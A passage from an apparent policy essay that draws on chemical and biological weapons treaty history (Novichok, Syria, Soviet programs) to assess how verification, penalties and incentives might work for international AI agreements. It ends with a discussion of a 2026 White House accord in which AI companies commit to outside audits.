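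Russia's violations were much smaller. In their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments blame the Russian state for using Novichok, a nerve agent, in Salisbury in 2018 and against Alexei Navalny in 2020. They say Russia later killed Navalny with the frog toxin epibatidine, and they have reported this to the OPCW as a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also fear that Russia did not destroy all its chemical weapons. According to Meduza, a Russian news outlet, Russia's representative to the OPCW argued that only the biological treaty should cover toxins. That would put the epibatidine case under a treaty that has no inspectors.

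At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning, but Stricker writes that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. The closest thing to a penalty there is a loss of influence. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Russia received 46 votes in November 2026 and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto such a vote, but losing one is unlikely to stop a government willing to poison its opponents abroad.

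Inspections still did things in Syria that the BWC could not have done in Russia. They led to the destruction of the declared plants, and when the government changed, an international body was ready to receive the documents and inspect the new sites. After the Soviet Union collapsed, by contrast, only Britain and the United States were asking Russia for its records, and they soon stopped.

A poisoning requires very little material, so inspecting factories may not prevent it. Similarly, monitoring large data centers would not reveal most banned uses of a trained AI model.

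### Remedies and the cases that test them

Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, propose reducing states' desire for biological weapons. They would keep terrorists from getting the necessary materials and expertise, but they doubt this would work against a government with money and trained scientists. For states, they recommend greater transparency, better attribution of outbreaks and a clear system of accountability, which correspond roughly to detection, proof and response.

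They want a permanent team under the UN Secretary-General that could quickly investigate an outbreak of unknown origin, because existing UN arrangements cover only natural disease and alleged attacks. They also suggest rewarding laboratories that volunteer for outside assessment with faster regulatory review, access to special funds or cheaper insurance. AI developers could receive similar rewards. These would give the people who run a site their own reason to be open, which treaties between governments do not.

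Better attribution has limits. In another essay in the collection, Gregory Lewis, a former head of a biosecurity research group at Oxford, guesses that the ability to attack secretly accounts for about half of states' interest in biological weapons. Good attribution might remove at most half of that, so he estimates it would reduce weapons activity by 10 to 25 percent. He thinks better intelligence on secret programs would do more. His figures are a judgment, but they fit the history, since the Soviet factories were preparing for a large war in which the attacker would be obvious.

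#### Proving one's own restraint

A state can give its rivals less reason to cheat by showing that it has stopped the banned work itself. The United States tried this in 1972, but the Soviet health minister's single tour of Fort Detrick could not prove that the American program had ended. A broader program of visits might have reassured Soviet officials who feared the United States, but it would have done less to persuade those who needed an American threat to justify their budgets.

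Governments could host more than one visit to their facilities. Several BWC parties already invite foreign experts to visit their laboratories, and Yassif and colleagues propose building on these visits. There are fewer sites worth visiting for AI. A government could show foreign officers a drone that requires human approval, but it could not prove that all its other drones do too.

#### Oversight by people who would pay for exposure

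Oversight can make a government weigh a loss to the whole country that it might otherwise ignore. Yassif and colleagues recognize that bureaucratic pressure can drive a weapons program that a country's leaders never chose. In the 1969 American review of biological weapons, civilians prevailed over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, while in Moscow secrecy kept most potential critics out of the decision.

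Yet senior Soviet party bodies knew about the program and approved it. Overseers help uphold a ban only if they can block a project and would lose something if other countries found out about it. In some democracies, a legislature that receives secret briefings on military AI could fill this role. Foreign governments cannot easily check whether such a body exists in China or Russia, let alone whether it has ever stopped a project.

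#### Civilian money for specialists

Ovchinnikov wanted money for a neglected science, so generous civilian funding might have removed his reason to offer the generals a weapon. Such funding would not have satisfied Smirnov, who needed a weapons program to lead. Foreign funding can also cause suspicion, as Russia's 2022 complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine showed.

Unlike Soviet biologists, most AI researchers can continue their work without a military sponsor because companies compete to hire them. Civilian funding would matter more to engineers in military laboratories and to small weapons companies whose main product a treaty would ban.

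#### Shared benefits

Rewards can deter cheating, as penalties do, if a state that cheats loses them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state offers the other state a better settlement as long as that state complies. In the table above, benefits worth 40 lower the threshold from 20 to 11 percent.

Article X of the BWC was supposed to provide such benefits. But Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that without an institution to define them, each state decides for itself what cooperation it owes. A benefit this vague is hard to withdraw, and the Soviet Union lost nothing under Article X while it was violating the treaty.

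An AI agreement could offer something more definite, such as advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to restrict them would add little, but relaxing the restrictions would be a reward. American officials would probably object that chips also strengthen the Chinese army. The offer would also lose value as China learned to make its own better chips.

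#### Penalties agreed in advance

Muldowney thinks that governments may misjudge the risk of punishment because few countries have said how they would respond to biological weapons. Iklé doubted that condemnation alone would hurt a violator, because people around the world would soon forget the violation. Yassif and colleagues therefore want governments to agree in advance how to respond to each kind of violation, using measures that no single state can veto. They take as their example a partnership of 40 states and the European Union that shares information on people involved in chemical attacks. Germany, France and Sweden have also brought cases in their own courts against members of Assad's government.

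Studies that Muldowney cites found that sanctions work better when the target knows exactly how to get them lifted. Iraq knew it had to prove that it had no banned weapons, but it couldn't, because it had destroyed many of them secretly. So a condition must be clear and also possible for an honest state to meet. A treaty that required proof that no copy of a banned AI model existed would have the same fault, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

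Governments may not carry out the penalties they have agreed on. According to NIPP (2026), an American defense institute skeptical of arms control, Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The private protests to Gorbachev in 1990 support this view. Agreeing on penalties in advance would make inaction more embarrassing but would not remove the interests that made silence attractive.

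#### Persuading states that the weapon is useless

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist and another contributor to the collection, would focus on how little states may gain from cheating. Iraq spent two decades and a great deal of money on biological weapons without producing effective ones. She blames a lack of expertise, leaders who interfered in technical decisions and the burdens of secrecy. She wants governments to publicize such failures to deter others from trying.

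This approach will not work for military AI that is already useful, but it could work for AI that its makers cannot control. In the same collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that the most contagious engineered germs have no value as weapons because they would also threaten the country that released them. A government convinced that an AI system would escape its control would have a similar reason not to build it. But a government may expect to gain a great deal from a powerful system and think it can manage the danger.

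### Who would have to agree

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". His paper *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) sets out what would have to change. Governments would all have to see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and agree that it required action. They would also have to limit the number of participants, since each additional one makes agreement harder.

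He doubts that China and Russia are willing. China has expressed concern about the use of AI as a weapon, but he thinks it believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also thinks China might negotiate to slow American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

Japan used biological weapons in China, and South Africa and Rhodesia used them against guerrillas, so he is wrong that they have been used only in two terrorist attacks. His main argument does not depend on that claim. The later understandings between Trump and Xi included no published means of checking them.

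Other scholars are less convinced that rivals need a shared scare to reach an agreement. States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis published by War on the Rocks, a defense policy website. Jane Vaynman's new book argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The Soviet Union's acceptance of missile inspections under Gorbachev fits her argument, as does Syria's cooperation after Assad, though it took a war to remove him.

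The BWC's history supports Lewis's view that agreement is easier among fewer states. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out the treaty's text in about four months in 1971, while the present Working Group, in which any of 189 parties can object, has spent four years on less ambitious proposals. But the two countries did not both keep the treaty. Lewis's conditions better explain how states reach an agreement than why they would comply with one.

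A small group of states could also agree to inspections or penalties that a worldwide conference would reject. Syrian activists have proposed a court for chemical weapons crimes that could begin with six to eight countries and add others later. A limit on giant training runs might start usefully with just the United States, China and the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Autonomous weapons are different because many armies can build or buy them. If only a small group banned them, its members would face outsiders who still had them, and would therefore gain more by cheating.

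Lewis opposes letting companies negotiate as equals of states because he thinks it would turn the talks into a seminar. The Paris declaration let them do so. His warning makes sense for decisions about war, but companies own most of the data centers that inspectors would need to visit.

### What the White House accord changes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

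The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that federal legislation could follow.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in early December. By 31 December each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish.

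Outside auditors could raise the chance that someone detects a dangerous practice. If they raised that chance from 0.5 to 0.7 while the chances of proof and response stayed at 0.5 and 0.3, the chance of punishment would still be only 10.5 percent, about half the threshold in the starting case. Even this figure overstates the auditors' effect on a ban, because the accord does not prohibit any use of AI. It also binds only companies, so it does not restrain an army that wants to use their models.

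Audits could still prepare for a treaty by training people to examine advanced models and producing methods that other countries could study. An American auditor could see a company's secrets without giving a foreign government a military advantage, which avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. But China has little reason to trust an auditor whom an American company chose and pays. An international inspector would be more credible but would have to see some of the same secrets.

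The federal government's own reviews of frontier models do even less to reassure other countries. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government set up a voluntary framework for these reviews but kept it confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates, asked Trump to release it. While the framework remains confidential, the Chinese government cannot use it as evidence that the United States is holding back.

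The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the model's conditions, since its fines are a real loss and fall on the company that decided to break the rule. But the Act exempts military AI, so no European government has yet accepted the same risk for its own armed forces.
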